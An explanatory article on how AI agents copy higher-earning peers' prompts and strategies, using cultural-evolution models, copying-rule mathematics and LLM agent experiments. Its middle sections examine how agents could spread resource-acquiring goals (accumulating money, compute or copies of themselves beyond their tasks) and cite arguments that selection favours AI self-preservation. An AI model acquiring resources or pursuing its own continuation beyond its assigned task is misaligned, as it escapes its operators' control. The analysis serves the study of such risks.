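# Payoff-biased copying of successful strategies in populations of AI agents

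## What payoff-biased copying is and why it matters for AI agents

Payoff-biased copying means adopting the behaviour of peers that earn more. Economists and researchers in cultural evolution have long modelled it in people, who copy the farming methods, fashions and business plans of those who seem to be doing well. AI agents, which are AI systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of a task, can do the same. An agent is usually a language model with instructions and tools. Much of what distinguishes one agent from another is text in a file, so an agent can sometimes copy a rival simply by copying that file.

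Suppose two agents take translation jobs on the same online marketplace. One earns $40 a day and the other earns $80. The lower earner sees the other's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task, and replaces its own with a copy. The new prompt has instructions to reply to every customer within a minute, check names and numbers twice, and spend any leftover money on renting more computing power. Perhaps only the quick replies explain the higher income, but the agent has copied all three instructions and will now rent computing power that no translation job requires.

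Two kinds of copying could have produced that swap. In payoff-biased copying, in the strict sense, an agent judges a specific behaviour by its payoff. It sees that quick replies bring in money, and the more they bring in, the more likely it is to adopt them. In success-biased copying, agents copy another agent because it is doing well overall, without knowing which of its traits caused the success.

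Authors often use "payoff bias" and "success bias" for the same thing. Hong's *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution* defines payoff-biased imitation as copying in which the chance of adopting a variant depends on some observed payoff, and gives "success bias" and "indirect bias" as other names. Baldini's *Two success-biased social learning strategies* (2013) applies "success-biased" both to adopting the variant with the best average payoff and to imitating the single most successful individual. *Do non-human animals copy successful and prestigious models?*, a review of animal research, uses the plainer labels "copy-if-better-variant" and "copy-if-better-model", where a model is the individual being copied.

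Copying high earners is the same as copying what made them successful if a single trait determines earnings. The two can differ once agents have a second trait. *Model 4*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural change, gives 10,000 simulated agents one trait that raises earnings by 10% and another that has no effect. Only 1% of agents start with the profitable trait, but those that do nearly always have the useless one too. Agents then copy both traits from high earners. Over 150 generations the profitable trait takes over and the useless one becomes almost as common, which is called hitch-hiking. Without the initial association the useless trait only drifts, and without the difference in earnings neither trait spreads. The model assumes the association and doesn't explain how it arose, but it shows that an association and a difference in earnings are enough for a useless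 trait to spread through a population that copies high earners.

Conformist copying and prestige-biased copying often appear alongside these. Conformist copying means adopting the most common behaviour more often than its share of the population would predict, regardless of its payoff. Prestige-biased copying means copying individuals whom others already look up to. In *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, Egozi and Ram (2023) treat prestige partly as a proxy for success and partly as a matter of how many copiers someone already has.

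Whether a higher-payoff behaviour spreads can depend on how agents copy. In *Social learning rules and the effectiveness of behavioural policy*, Veltri and Acerbi (2026) simulated 400 agents, a quarter of whom started with a behaviour that had a higher average payoff. When all agents copied by payoff, the behaviour reached everyone within 150 steps. When all copied the majority, it almost disappeared because fewer than half had started with it. With prestige copying, its share was 22.5 percent, close to the initial 25 percent.

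### Selection without births or deaths

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants contribute more to later generations than others do (selection). Lewontin pointed out that these conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so cultural inheritance would satisfy them as well as genetic inheritance. Selection also does not require scarcity, since two strains of bacteria with different division times undergo selection even when they have more broth than they need. By the same reasoning, selection can act on the two translation agents even if they do not compete for the same customers.

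Copying can meet all three conditions. Heredity is present because an agent that adopts a peer's prompt comes to resemble that peer, and selection is present because high earners attract more copiers than low earners. Variation comes from differences in the starting prompts and from changes that copiers make, by mistake or on purpose. Variation is the easiest condition to lose, because perfectly faithful copying reduces it, and once every agent runs the same prompt there is nothing left to select. For example, a marketplace could begin the year with a hundred agents running fifty prompts and end it with the same hundred agents all running one. Evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread in populations, routinely uses the fact that copying can meet these conditions, and its models of imitation usually behave just like models of natural selection.

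Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, distinguish slow from fast cultural selection. In slow selection, a skill spreads because those who have it leave more offspring, who learn it from their parents. Some dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, may be an example. They probe the sea floor with sponges on their beaks, daughters learn this from their mothers, and there is evidence that mothers who do it have more young. In fast selection, individuals compete for learners, and a trait's success depends on how many learners pick it up. A trait can spread this way several times over within one lifetime. Payoff-biased copying among AI agents is a form of fast selection.

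*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that built variation, heredity and selection into a population of language-model agents. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each answer earned 100 units of currency. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but every token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

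Accuracy in the first market rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the second it fell from 37 to 10 percent, as instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the agents left at the end had prompts descended from a single original. The agents never learned the payment rule and had no memory, so they can't have been scheming to save tokens. In a control without payments, where chance alone decided which agents to replace, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. Ten runs were too few to tell that rise from noise, but if the rise is real, rewording alone tends to produce prompts that favor careful work, and selection in the second market had to overcome that tendency.

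Accuracy fell in the second market even though the market put no price on it. The market charged models for writing out their working, and models that write out less of it make more mistakes. Biologists call such traits correlated traits, which change under selection because they tend to occur together with the trait that selection rewards. In the tutorial's simulation, the useless trait spread because of who happened to have it first. Here the association came from the way the model works, and rewording the prompts did not break it.

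Treating bankruptcy as death makes little difference in this experiment. The agents differed only in their prompts, so the outcome would have been the same if each bankrupt agent had started over with a fresh balance and a reworded copy of a richer peer's prompt. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has no deaths. It simulates a fixed population of 512 users who each run an AI assistant. After a round of games, a user looks at a random peer and may switch to that peer's setup, with a probability that rises with the gap in payoffs. These switches change the mix of setups in the population.

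### What one agent can copy from another

How much comes along with the useful part depends on what the copier has access to. An AI agent can copy at least five kinds of thing:

- Observed actions. The copier sees what a peer did, and perhaps what it earned, and does likewise. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents running the model gpt-oss-120b could copy the choices of their neighbours in a network. The peer's reasons stay behind unless the copier guesses them.
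- System prompts. These are short, readable and easy to replace. They can state a goal outright, as the instruction to rent more computing power does.
- Skill files, which are written procedures that an agent reads when solving a task. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a survey of skills on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes them as modules that set out workflows, ways of using tools, constraints and expert knowledge, sometimes with runnable scripts attached. They add abilities without any retraining. An agent need not even choose to copy one: *SkillClaw* (2026) collects records of use from many people's agents, improves the shared skills centrally and sends the new versions back to every agent.
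- Training data. A developer can train one model on another's outputs. This passes on habits that nobody wrote down, and they are hard to inspect afterwards.
- Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Copying them reproduces the entire model. An agent that takes over both the weights and the prompt of a peer has in effect become that peer, and at this point copying and replication are the same event.

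The first three leave the underlying model unchanged, but *DarwinX* (2026) suggests that their effects can be more than superficial. Its system makes small edits only to the prompts, tools, notes and control flow around the base model, and keeps an edit only if the agent then solves something new without failing at what it could do before. All the reported improvement comes from this outer layer, which is also the layer agents could most easily copy from one another.

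### The argument in four links

The reason to worry about agents that imitate the rich is a chain of four claims:

1. Agents copy peers that earn a lot.
2. The copy carries the peer's goal, meaning what it is trying to bring about, as well as its strategy, the procedure it uses to get there.
3. The goals that earn most are resource-acquiring ones: they lead an agent to gather money, compute or copies of itself beyond what its assigned task needs.
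4. Copying makes selection for such goals faster than replication alone would.

Each link can fail while the others hold.

Agents may copy often without favouring high earners. In the network experiment with gpt-oss-120b, copying was common but only weakly associated with payoff. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) found that language-model agents gained nothing from observing their peers, in a setting where a simple algorithm did. Payoff bias can also be weak in people. *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) found that players' choices in an online cooperation game fitted payoff bias better than conformity or prestige, but the effect was small compared with the players' general willingness to cooperate.

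If agents do copy the rich, they may copy goals as well as strategies. A translator that copies only the habit of quick replies has a new strategy but the same goal. One that copies the whole prompt also gets a sentence about renting computing power, and it may then pursue this as an end or drop it when the task changes. In theory, goals can spread through copying. *Model 4* describes work from 1985 by Boyd and Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, in which learners copy a successful person's trait together with that person's preference for it, and both can then become extreme. The simulation by Willis and colleagues can't show whether this happens among AI agents, because it assumes that every act of copying passes on something close to a goal. Its users copy a choice of model and an attitude, Selfish or Collective, and never see the strategy that the peer's assistant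 follows.

Whether copying spreads greed among AI agents depends on what the market rewards. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resource accumulation. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) find this argument uncompelling as it stands, partly because people direct so much of AI's development. When Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market that fined mistakes, the agents' prompts came to include instructions like "Double-check your calculations", which is roughly what a customer would want. The outcome also depends on how agents measure success. If they rank their peers by money in hand, an agent that hoards will look successful whether or not it works well, and others will copy it. Hoarding has no such advantage when agents rank their peers by quality of work.

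The claim about speed rests largely on human history. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that human genetic evolution is slow and that culture has recently done far more to raise human abilities. Copying also lets an agent pass on what it has learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models the inheritance of acquired improvements as a separate influence on how fast AI systems adapt, and a press release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN lists it among the ways AI evolution could outpace biology. But the advantage of copying over reproduction may be much smaller for programs than for people, because a human generation takes decades, while an operator can launch a second instance of a software agent in moments, with everything in the original's prompt and notes.

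The worry also depends less on this step than on the others. If agents ignore high earners, copy their methods without their goals, or find that greed does not increase their payoffs, then copying gives resource-acquiring goals no systematic advantage. But if the only problem is that copying is no faster than replication, those goals still spread, just later.

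## How single acts of copying change a population

A copying rule gives the probability that an agent switches to a peer's strategy, based on what the agent can observe of both their payoffs. Most models in this field use one of four rules. In each, Δ is the peer's payoff minus the agent's own.

- Imitate if better. The agent looks at one peer and copies it whenever Δ is positive. It only needs to know which of the two earned more.
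- Imitate the best. The agent copies the highest earner it can see. For this it needs everyone's payoffs, or at least a leaderboard. The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues came close to this rule, with copying only from the top five earners.
- Proportional imitation. The agent looks at one peer, ignores it if it earned the same or less, and otherwise copies it with a probability proportional to Δ. It needs to know the size of the gap and also the largest gap possible, because the probability is usually the one divided by the other.
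- The Fermi rule. The agent looks at one peer and copies it with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where β is the selection strength, a number for how strongly a payoff difference sways the decision. The agent needs to know the size of the gap. At Δ = 0 it tosses a coin, and it sometimes copies a peer that earns less. The name comes from physics, where the same curve gives the chance that a particle occupies an energy level.

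The two translators earn $40 and $80 a day. If earnings on their marketplace always lie between $0 and $100, their payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 are 0.4 and 0.8. When the poorer agent compares itself with the richer one, it always copies under imitate if better, copies with probability 0.4 under proportional imitation, and copies with probability 0.6 under the Fermi rule with β = 1. When the richer agent compares itself with the poorer one, it keeps its own prompt under the first two rules, but under the Fermi rule it switches to the worse prompt with probability 0.4.

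### Selection strength

Most simulations of copying among language-model agents use the Fermi rule. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) adopted it in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* because one number, β, covers everything from pure chance to strict imitation. When β is near zero, payoffs hardly matter and strategies spread or vanish by luck. When β is very large, an agent copies any peer that earns even slightly more and never copies one that earns less.

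The effect of β depends on the scale of the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) notes that the two enter the rule only as a product, so multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Willis and colleagues set β = 1 and scaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1. In their simulation, a user with the lowest possible payoff copies one with the highest 73 percent of the time, which is the maximum, and the reverse happens 27 percent of the time. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, also set β = 1, but in a game where each player starts with 40 units and a payoff gap of 5 units raises the copying probability above 0.99. The same β therefore gives fairly weak selection in Willis and colleagues' simulation and something close to strict imitation in Huynh, Pham and colleagues' game. When Willis and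 colleagues reran their simulation with β at 0.25 and at 4, which changes the maximum copying probability to 0.56 and 0.98, the final mix of setups changed.

An agent can sometimes earn more with a smaller β, as Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) found in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*. Their learners reflect rather than copy, using the Fermi formula to compare what they earned with what their other option would have earned. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating, the learner with the larger β earned more. But in a snowdrift game, where it pays to do the opposite of what the other player does, a learner with β = 2 out-earned one with β = 16. If the pair settles on the arrangement that pays the more erratic, β = 2 learner less, that learner loses little by switching and does so almost half the times it gets the chance. Its more sensitive partner then switches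 too, which leaves them in the arrangement that pays the erratic learner more.

### Schlag's case for proportional imitation

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (working paper 1996, journal version 1998), Schlag asked which rule an agent should adopt if it knows very little. Agents in the model repeatedly choose among several actions. Each action gives a random payoff from its own fixed distribution, within known bounds. Between rounds, an agent sees one other agent's action and payoff from the round just played, and it remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower the population's expected average payoff, whatever the payoff distributions are and however many agents currently use each action. He called such rules "improving".

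An agent following an improving rule can switch only to an action it has just observed. If it sometimes switched to any other action, it would lose by doing so in situations where its own action and the observed one are equally good and all others yield the minimum payoff, and such a situation is always possible.

The "imitate if better" rule only copies, but it can still lower a population's average payoff. Schlag's counterexample compares a safe action with a risky one. Suppose the safe action always pays $30, while the risky action pays $100 with a 40% chance and nothing otherwise, for an average of $40. When a safe agent and a risky agent observe each other, the risky agent has earned nothing 60% of the time and switches to the safe action. The safe agent sees the other earn $100 only 40% of the time, so it switches less often. The population therefore drifts towards the safe action,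 even though it pays $10 less on average.

Proportional imitation gives the right result in this case. A risky agent that earned nothing sees a gap of $30 and switches with probability 0.3, while a safe agent that sees $100 has a gap of $70 and switches with probability 0.7. Weighting each probability by how often that case occurs gives a flow of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 towards the safe action and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 towards the risky one. The net flow towards the risky action is 0.10, which equals the $10 difference in average payoff divided by the $100 range.

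Schlag's main theorem is that a copying rule is improving if and only if the chance of switching from one strategy to another, minus the chance of switching back, is proportional to the payoff difference. An agent sees only single payoffs, some of them lucky, but the luck averages out because the rule is linear. Dividing the payoff difference by the full payoff range gives the fastest improvement that keeps every probability at or below 1.

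Several rules tie for fastest, and Schlag preferred proportional imitation because it is the only one that never copies a worse performer. It also involves the least switching. Under another of the tied rules, an agent ignores its peer's payoff and copies with a probability that rises as its own payoff falls. The $40 translator copies with probability 0.6 and the $80 one with probability 0.2, and the difference of 0.4 is the same as under proportional imitation. A population can therefore move towards high payoffs even when agents keep their earnings secret, as long as less successful agents are more likely to copy.

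The Fermi rule fails Schlag's test because the probability of copying is not linear in the payoff difference. With the safe and risky payoffs on a 0–1 scale, the rule moves agents towards the better, risky action at β = 1 but towards the safe one at β = 10, with the switch a little below β = 5. Under strong selection (large β), the Fermi rule behaves much like imitate if better and makes the same mistake of favouring the safe action.

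How far Schlag's argument applies to AI agents depends on how ignorant they are. Schlag notes that if agents could see the expected payoff of each action, imitate if better would be the best rule, and that an agent with full information would simply pick the best action. A language-model agent with a log of its peers' earnings falls somewhere in between. Proportional imitation also needs a known upper limit on payoffs, which money doesn't have. And an agent that can see two peers between rounds should use a modified version of the rule, as Schlag showed in *Which one should I imitate?*

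### From one copy to a whole population

Suppose that a share x of a very large population uses strategy A and the rest use strategy B. Let A's payoff exceed B's by Δ, and let every agent look at one random peer per round. Nothing changes when an agent looks at a peer with the same strategy. In a fraction (1 − x)x of cases a B agent looks at an A agent, and it switches with probability p(Δ). In an equal fraction of cases an A agent looks at a B agent, and it switches with probability p(−Δ). The change in A's share over one round is therefore

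x(1 − x) × [p(Δ) − p(−Δ)].

The factor x(1 − x) is the same whichever rule the agents use. It is small when A is rare, because few agents meet anyone using A, and small again when almost everyone has switched. Growth is fastest in the middle, so A's share follows an S-shaped curve.

The value of the bracket depends on the copying rule. It is 1 under imitate if better whenever A earns more, however small the difference. It is Δ/R under proportional imitation, where R is the range of possible payoffs, and tanh(βΔ/2) under the Fermi rule. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 and roughly equals its input near zero. It appears here because the Fermi probability can be written as ½[1 + tanh(βΔ/2)], as in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010), and subtracting the same expression with −Δ in place of Δ leaves only the tanh.

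The result for proportional imitation, x(1 − x)Δ/R, is the replicator equation. The population's average payoff is x times A's payoff plus (1 − x) times B's, so A's payoff minus the average is (1 − x)Δ. Multiplying this difference by A's share, x, gives x(1 − x)Δ, and R only sets the speed. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, note that biologists get the same equation from organisms that reproduce in proportion to their fitness. This is the formal reason copying can stand in for births and deaths.

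Schlag proved the link between proportional imitation and the replicator equation for large populations over a limited number of rounds. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives a more elementary proof in which each agent plays only one game before comparing payoffs. The proof works because the rule is linear, and Fontanari points out that the Fermi rule therefore doesn't lead to the replicator equation. For small payoff gaps, the two are still very close apart from speed. With β = 1 and Δ = 0.4, the tanh term is 0.197, about half the 0.4 that proportional imitation gives. The users simulated by Willis and colleagues therefore roughly follow the replicator equation at half speed. With a large β, the term levels off at 1, and a bigger advantage no longer makes a strategy spread faster.

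The first round is easy to work out by hand. Let 100 of 1,000 translators use the $80 prompt and 900 use the $40 prompt. About 90 of the 900 poorer agents look at a richer one. Under proportional imitation 40 percent of those 90 copy, which makes 36, and nobody switches the other way, so the better prompt goes from 100 users to 136. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, about 54 of the 90 copy. But about 90 of the richer agents also look at a poorer one, and 36 of them switch to the worse prompt. The net gain is only 18. Repeating the calculation gives these shares for the better prompt, in percent:

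| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate if better | 10 | 19 | 34 | 57 | 97 | over 99 | over 99 |
| Fermi, β = 10 | 10 | 19 | 33 | 55 | 95 | over 99 | over 99 |
| Proportional imitation | 10 | 14 | 18 | 24 | 40 | 85 | over 99 |
| Fermi, β = 1 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 22 | 42 | 85 |

The better prompt spreads to 90 percent of the population after 11 rounds of proportional imitation and after 23 rounds of the Fermi rule with β = 1. Under the imitate-the-best rule, with a leaderboard every agent can read, all 900 agents with the worse prompt would switch in the first round.

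These figures assume that the two prompts keep earning $80 and $40 however many agents use them. Quick replies might stop attracting extra customers once every translator offers them. Δ would then shrink as x grew, and if it reached zero while both prompts were still in use, they would coexist at that point. A strategy may instead earn more than its rival only once it is common, in which case it dies out unless its initial share is above some threshold. The equations also assume an infinite, well-mixed population, in which any agent is equally likely to meet any other. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, review what happens when agents interact only with their neighbours in a network, and conclude that details of the copying rule can then change the outcome qualitatively.

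### When the population is small

In a finite population, a better strategy can disappear by chance. If only one agent uses it, that agent may copy another agent's strategy before anyone copies its own.

Traulsen and Hauert show how to calculate the chance that a single newcomer takes over the whole population. Suppose that agents update one at a time, that j out of N of them use strategy A, and that A has a constant advantage Δ. Under the Fermi rule, the probability of losing a user in the next step divided by the probability of gaining one is p(−Δ)/p(Δ), which simplifies to e^(−βΔ). Call this ratio γ. The chance of takeover is 0 with no users and 1 with N users, and it rises with each user in between. Each additional user raises it by γ times as much as the one before. If the first user contributes φ, the next contributes γφ, the one after that γ²φ, and so on. All N contributions must add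 up to 1, so

φ = 1/(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(N−1)) = (1 − e^(−βΔ))/(1 − e^(−NβΔ)).

With N = 100 and βΔ = 0.1, a single newcomer takes over with a probability of about 9.5 percent. A neutral trait, which makes no difference to payoffs, has γ = 1 and a probability of 1/N, or 1 percent. A trait with an equally large disadvantage has about a five in a million chance of taking over.

An advantageous trait faces nearly all of its risk of dying out at the start, when few agents use it. With five initial users instead of one, its chance of takeover rises from 9.5 to 39 percent, and with twenty it is 86 percent. Enlarging the population makes little difference to this trait, which still has a 9.5 percent chance when it starts with one user among 10,000 agents, whereas a neutral trait's chance falls to one in 10,000. Even a trait with a large advantage often dies out. If one translator discovers the $80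 prompt while everyone else earns $40, the Fermi rule with β = 1 gives the prompt only a 33 percent chance of taking over.

That result depends more on the Fermi rule than on the size of the population. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) observes that if agents never copy a worse performer, chance affects the timing of changes but not their direction. Under proportional imitation or imitate if better, the $80 prompt would be certain to take over as long as payoffs were steady. If payoffs varied, the prompt could still die out, because its only user might earn little just when it compares itself with a luckier peer. Anyone estimating how often a new disposition would catch on among real agents therefore needs to know how often those agents copy worse performers.

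Population size can also change which strategy wins. Huynh and colleagues had five deployed models play a game in groups of six. Players could pay into a shared pool over ten rounds, and if the pool fell short of its target, they risked losing all their savings. The models did not copy one another. Instead, the researchers used the measured payoffs to calculate the effects of Fermi copying, assuming that newcomers are so rare that each one takes over or vanishes before the next arrives. In a population of six agents, all in one group, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to pay in less than its groupmates. In a population of 30, randomly mixed into groups, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid exactly an equal share, when the risk of loss was moderate or high.

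The winner changed at a population size of seven or eight agents. When the population is a single group, all agents depend on the same pool, so whoever pays in less earns more than the others, even if the shortfall makes the group fail. In a larger population, a Qwen3-235B newcomer makes its own group more likely to fail, while most Gemini agents play in groups without it and keep their savings. The winners stayed the same under stronger selection but not under weak selection.

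### Copying does not invent

Copying can only redistribute strategies that somebody already uses. Traulsen and Hauert call such dynamics non-innovative, because a strategy that has gone extinct never reappears. Unlike an agent that only copies, one that works out its best reply to what everyone else is doing can arrive at a strategy that nobody uses. The 1,000 translators will all end up earning $80, even if a prompt that nobody has written would earn $100.

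Simulations usually get around this with random changes, called mutations. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, each user's choice of model and choice of attitude has a 0.25 percent chance per round of changing at random. With 512 users, that makes two or three changes a round. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) uses 900 agents and a much lower rate, which produces about one change every hundred rounds. The mutations there are meant to keep the population from getting stuck with a single strategy forever. In both simulations, mutations pick from a fixed set of options, so they can bring back a lost strategy but can't add a new one.

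Real agents can do more than that. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, for example, rewording introduced new instructions into the prompts. People also depart from pure copying. In an experiment by Malawski that Schlag mentions, more than 30 percent of participants switched to actions other than the one they had just observed. Copying can spread a resource-acquiring disposition but cannot produce the first one. Some agent has to get it another way, perhaps from its training, its operator's instructions or a careless rewording.

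### Copying does not always raise payoffs

An agent that copies a richer peer may gain nothing. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) calls such cases worsening moves. They arise when agents differ in ways that copying doesn't change. A translator of restaurant menus can copy the prompt of a highly paid legal translator, but it doesn't get the law firms as customers, and the new prompt may suit menus worse than the old one did. The Fermi rule can't detect this because it compares the two agents' current earnings and doesn't consider what the copier would earn after switching.

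Even among identical agents, copying depends on differences in payoff, not on the payoff level. If everyone's income fell by $20 overnight, Δ would be the same and copying would continue unchanged. When each strategy has a fixed payoff, the average payoff still rises under the replicator equation, at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs across the population. This is a version of a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher proved for natural selection. But when a strategy's payoff depends on what others do, the average can fall.

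The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. In the version that Roca and colleagues use, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 5. If 90 percent of a large population cooperates, cooperators earn 2.7 on average and defectors earn 4.6. At 50 percent, they earn 1.5 and 3. Defectors earn more at every mixture, so agents that copy high earners keep switching to defection, and the average payoff falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does. Each switch raises the payoff of the agent that makes it but lowers the payoffs of those it meets. Schlag's guarantee does not rule out this decline, because it assumes fixed payoffs. His extension to games guarantees only a better reply to what the other side is currently doing.

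Weak selection slows this decline and leaves more to chance. Traulsen and colleagues analyzed a similar game with 20 agents. If half the agents cooperate at the start, the researchers' formula gives cooperation an 11 percent chance of taking over when β = 0.01 and less than a one-in-a-billion chance when β = 0.1.

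## Whom AI agents copy, and how well payoffs guide them

Whether copying high earners helps the copiers depends on how well earnings reflect the strategy behind them. If one prompt always earns $80 a day and another always earns $40, an agent needs to compare its earnings with those of a peer using the other prompt only once to pick the better one. But earnings usually depend on luck as well, and an agent that looks for the highest earner in a large group will often find the luckiest agent rather than the one with the best strategy.

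### Luck at the top of the ranking

Suppose some translation agents run a steady prompt that earns $40 every day. Others run a risky prompt that bids only for large contracts. It earns $200 on one day in ten and $10 on the other nine, for an average of $29 a day. When one steady agent compares its earnings with one risky agent's after a single day, the comparison correctly favors the steady prompt nine times out of ten.

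When 50 agents use each prompt, the chance that none of the agents using the risky prompt has a good day is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. On the other 99.5 percent of days, the top earner is using the worse prompt. If everyone then copies the top earner, all 100 agents end up with the risky prompt, and average income falls from $34.50 to $29.

Longer records help only if they are very long. The chance that the highest total belongs to a risky agent is, in percent:

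| Agents on each prompt | After 1 day | After 30 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | under 1 |
| 5 | 41 | 62 | under 1 |
| 50 | 99.5 | over 99.9 | 1.5 |

A month of records is a worse guide to whom to copy than a day of records. Over 30 days, a steady agent earns $1,200. A risky agent can expect three good days in that time and needs five to earn more than the steady agent. About one risky agent in six gets that many, so in a group of 50 at least one almost certainly will.

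The organisation theorist James March published a general version of this result in 1991, which Liu and Tsay (2023) describe in *A normative theory of luck*. In his version, competitors draw their performance from bell curves with different averages and variances (how widely the outcomes spread). As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the one with the highest variance, whatever its average. Competitors with a low average then have a reason to gamble, since they could not otherwise come first.

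How badly luck misleads a copier depends on the copying rule. In Schlag's example, a safe action spreads despite its lower average payoff because agents compare themselves with one peer at a time, which favours whatever wins most often. Agents that copy from the top of a leaderboard make the opposite mistake and favour whatever occasionally wins by the largest margin. Copying the best performer spreads a better prompt fastest when payoffs are steady, but it is very sensitive to luck.

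Unseen failures make the error worse because they also mislead agents that take averages. If a careful translator compared the average earnings of all 50 risky agents with those of the steady ones, the steady average would be higher on 88 percent of days. But if the marketplace hides any agent that earned less than $20 that day, then on a typical day 45 of the risky agents are hidden and the remaining five have all earned $200. The translator sees an average of $200 for the risky prompt and $40 for the steady one. Bankruptcy has a similar effect when failed agents leave no record.

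Such samples easily mislead people. *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes an experiment in which participants bet on whether university graduates or dropouts were more likely to succeed as company founders. Among those who had seen examples of successful graduates, 87 percent bet on graduates, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen examples of successful dropouts.

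Luck can also build on itself. An agent that wins a large contract early can rent more computing power, take on more jobs and collect more reviews, which bring in more customers. In a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, performance depends on skill and on how strongly success feeds further success, and competitors differ less in skill than in the strength of this feedback. The highest performers are therefore mostly those with the strongest feedback and a lucky start, and their expected skill is lower than that of the performers just below them.

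Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts that appeared in the American pop charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit could expect their next single to reach between 40th and 45th place at best. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects for their next single. Such a reversal can occur without rich-get-richer effects. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) describe a simple model with no delayed effects and no relation between skill and risk-taking, in which the average skill of those who survive selection can still rise at first and later fall.

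Denrell and Liu's model is a concern for payoffs such as money and compute, because an agent can spend them to earn more. An agent's total wealth is therefore probably a worse guide to how good its strategy is than what it earns from a fixed budget.

### People who imitate lucky risk-takers

Offerman and Schotter (2007), in *Imitation and Luck*, tested whether people allow for luck when they copy successful people. Participants made a risky decision whose outcome depended partly on luck. Beforehand, they could look at the choices of earlier participants who had faced the same problem, ranked by success. They could have picked a sample that helped them work out the best choice, but they mostly looked at lucky risk-takers and copied them.

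A second experiment used the takeover game, in which a buyer bids for a company whose value only the owner knows. In the standard version, the company is worth anything from $0 to $100 to its owner and 1.5 times that to the buyer. The owner accepts any bid that covers the company's value. A $60 bid therefore succeeds only when the company is worth $60 or less to the owner, and such companies are worth $30 to their owners on average. That makes them worth $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on the average purchase. But a buyer who bids $60 and gets a company worth $59 to its owner makes $28.50, while someone who bids $20 can make at most $10. The top of the ranking is therefore full of high bidders, although high bids lose money on average.

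Imitation made overbidding worse in this version of the game but helped in another, where the usual mistake is to bid too little. *Imitation and luck* (2009) concludes that "imitate the best" describes people's behaviour well even though it was not the best policy in any of the tasks. It also reports that people who could look at others appeared more risk-seeking than those who decided alone.

This could help resource-acquiring dispositions spread even where they don't raise average income. A translator that spends its leftover money on computing power does very well in a month with plenty of work and loses what it spent in a month without it. A prompt that encourages this could lower average income and still appear at the top of the leaderboard, because it makes income more variable. The same is true of any other risky habit, so the effect helps resource-acquiring dispositions only where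 they involve taking risks. Copying the most successful isn't always a mistake, however. Liu and Tsay point out that they may be both luckier and better than the rest, and that copying them imprecisely can lead to useful discoveries.

### Sixteen agents on a payoff map

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng gave language models a task that Mason and Watts had given to people in 2012. Sixteen agents, all running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, searched a map of 101 by 101 points. Each point had a hidden payoff between 0 and 100, and only one point had a payoff of 100. In each of 15 rounds, an agent saw all the earlier choices and payoffs, both its own and those of its three neighbours in a network, then chose a point and received that point's payoff. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise the sum of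 its own payoffs and did not mention copying. They used eight networks and 60 maps of varying difficulty, which made 480 games for each kind of agent.

The researchers counted a choice as copying if it lay within three grid units of any neighbour's previous choice. They also calculated the correlation between how often an agent copied and how much it earned, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly.

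| Who searched | Choices that counted as copying | Correlation of copying with own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, default prompt | 77% | 0.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b, random first choice | 86% | 0.42 |
| People | 54% | 0.69 |
| Two statistical search programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |

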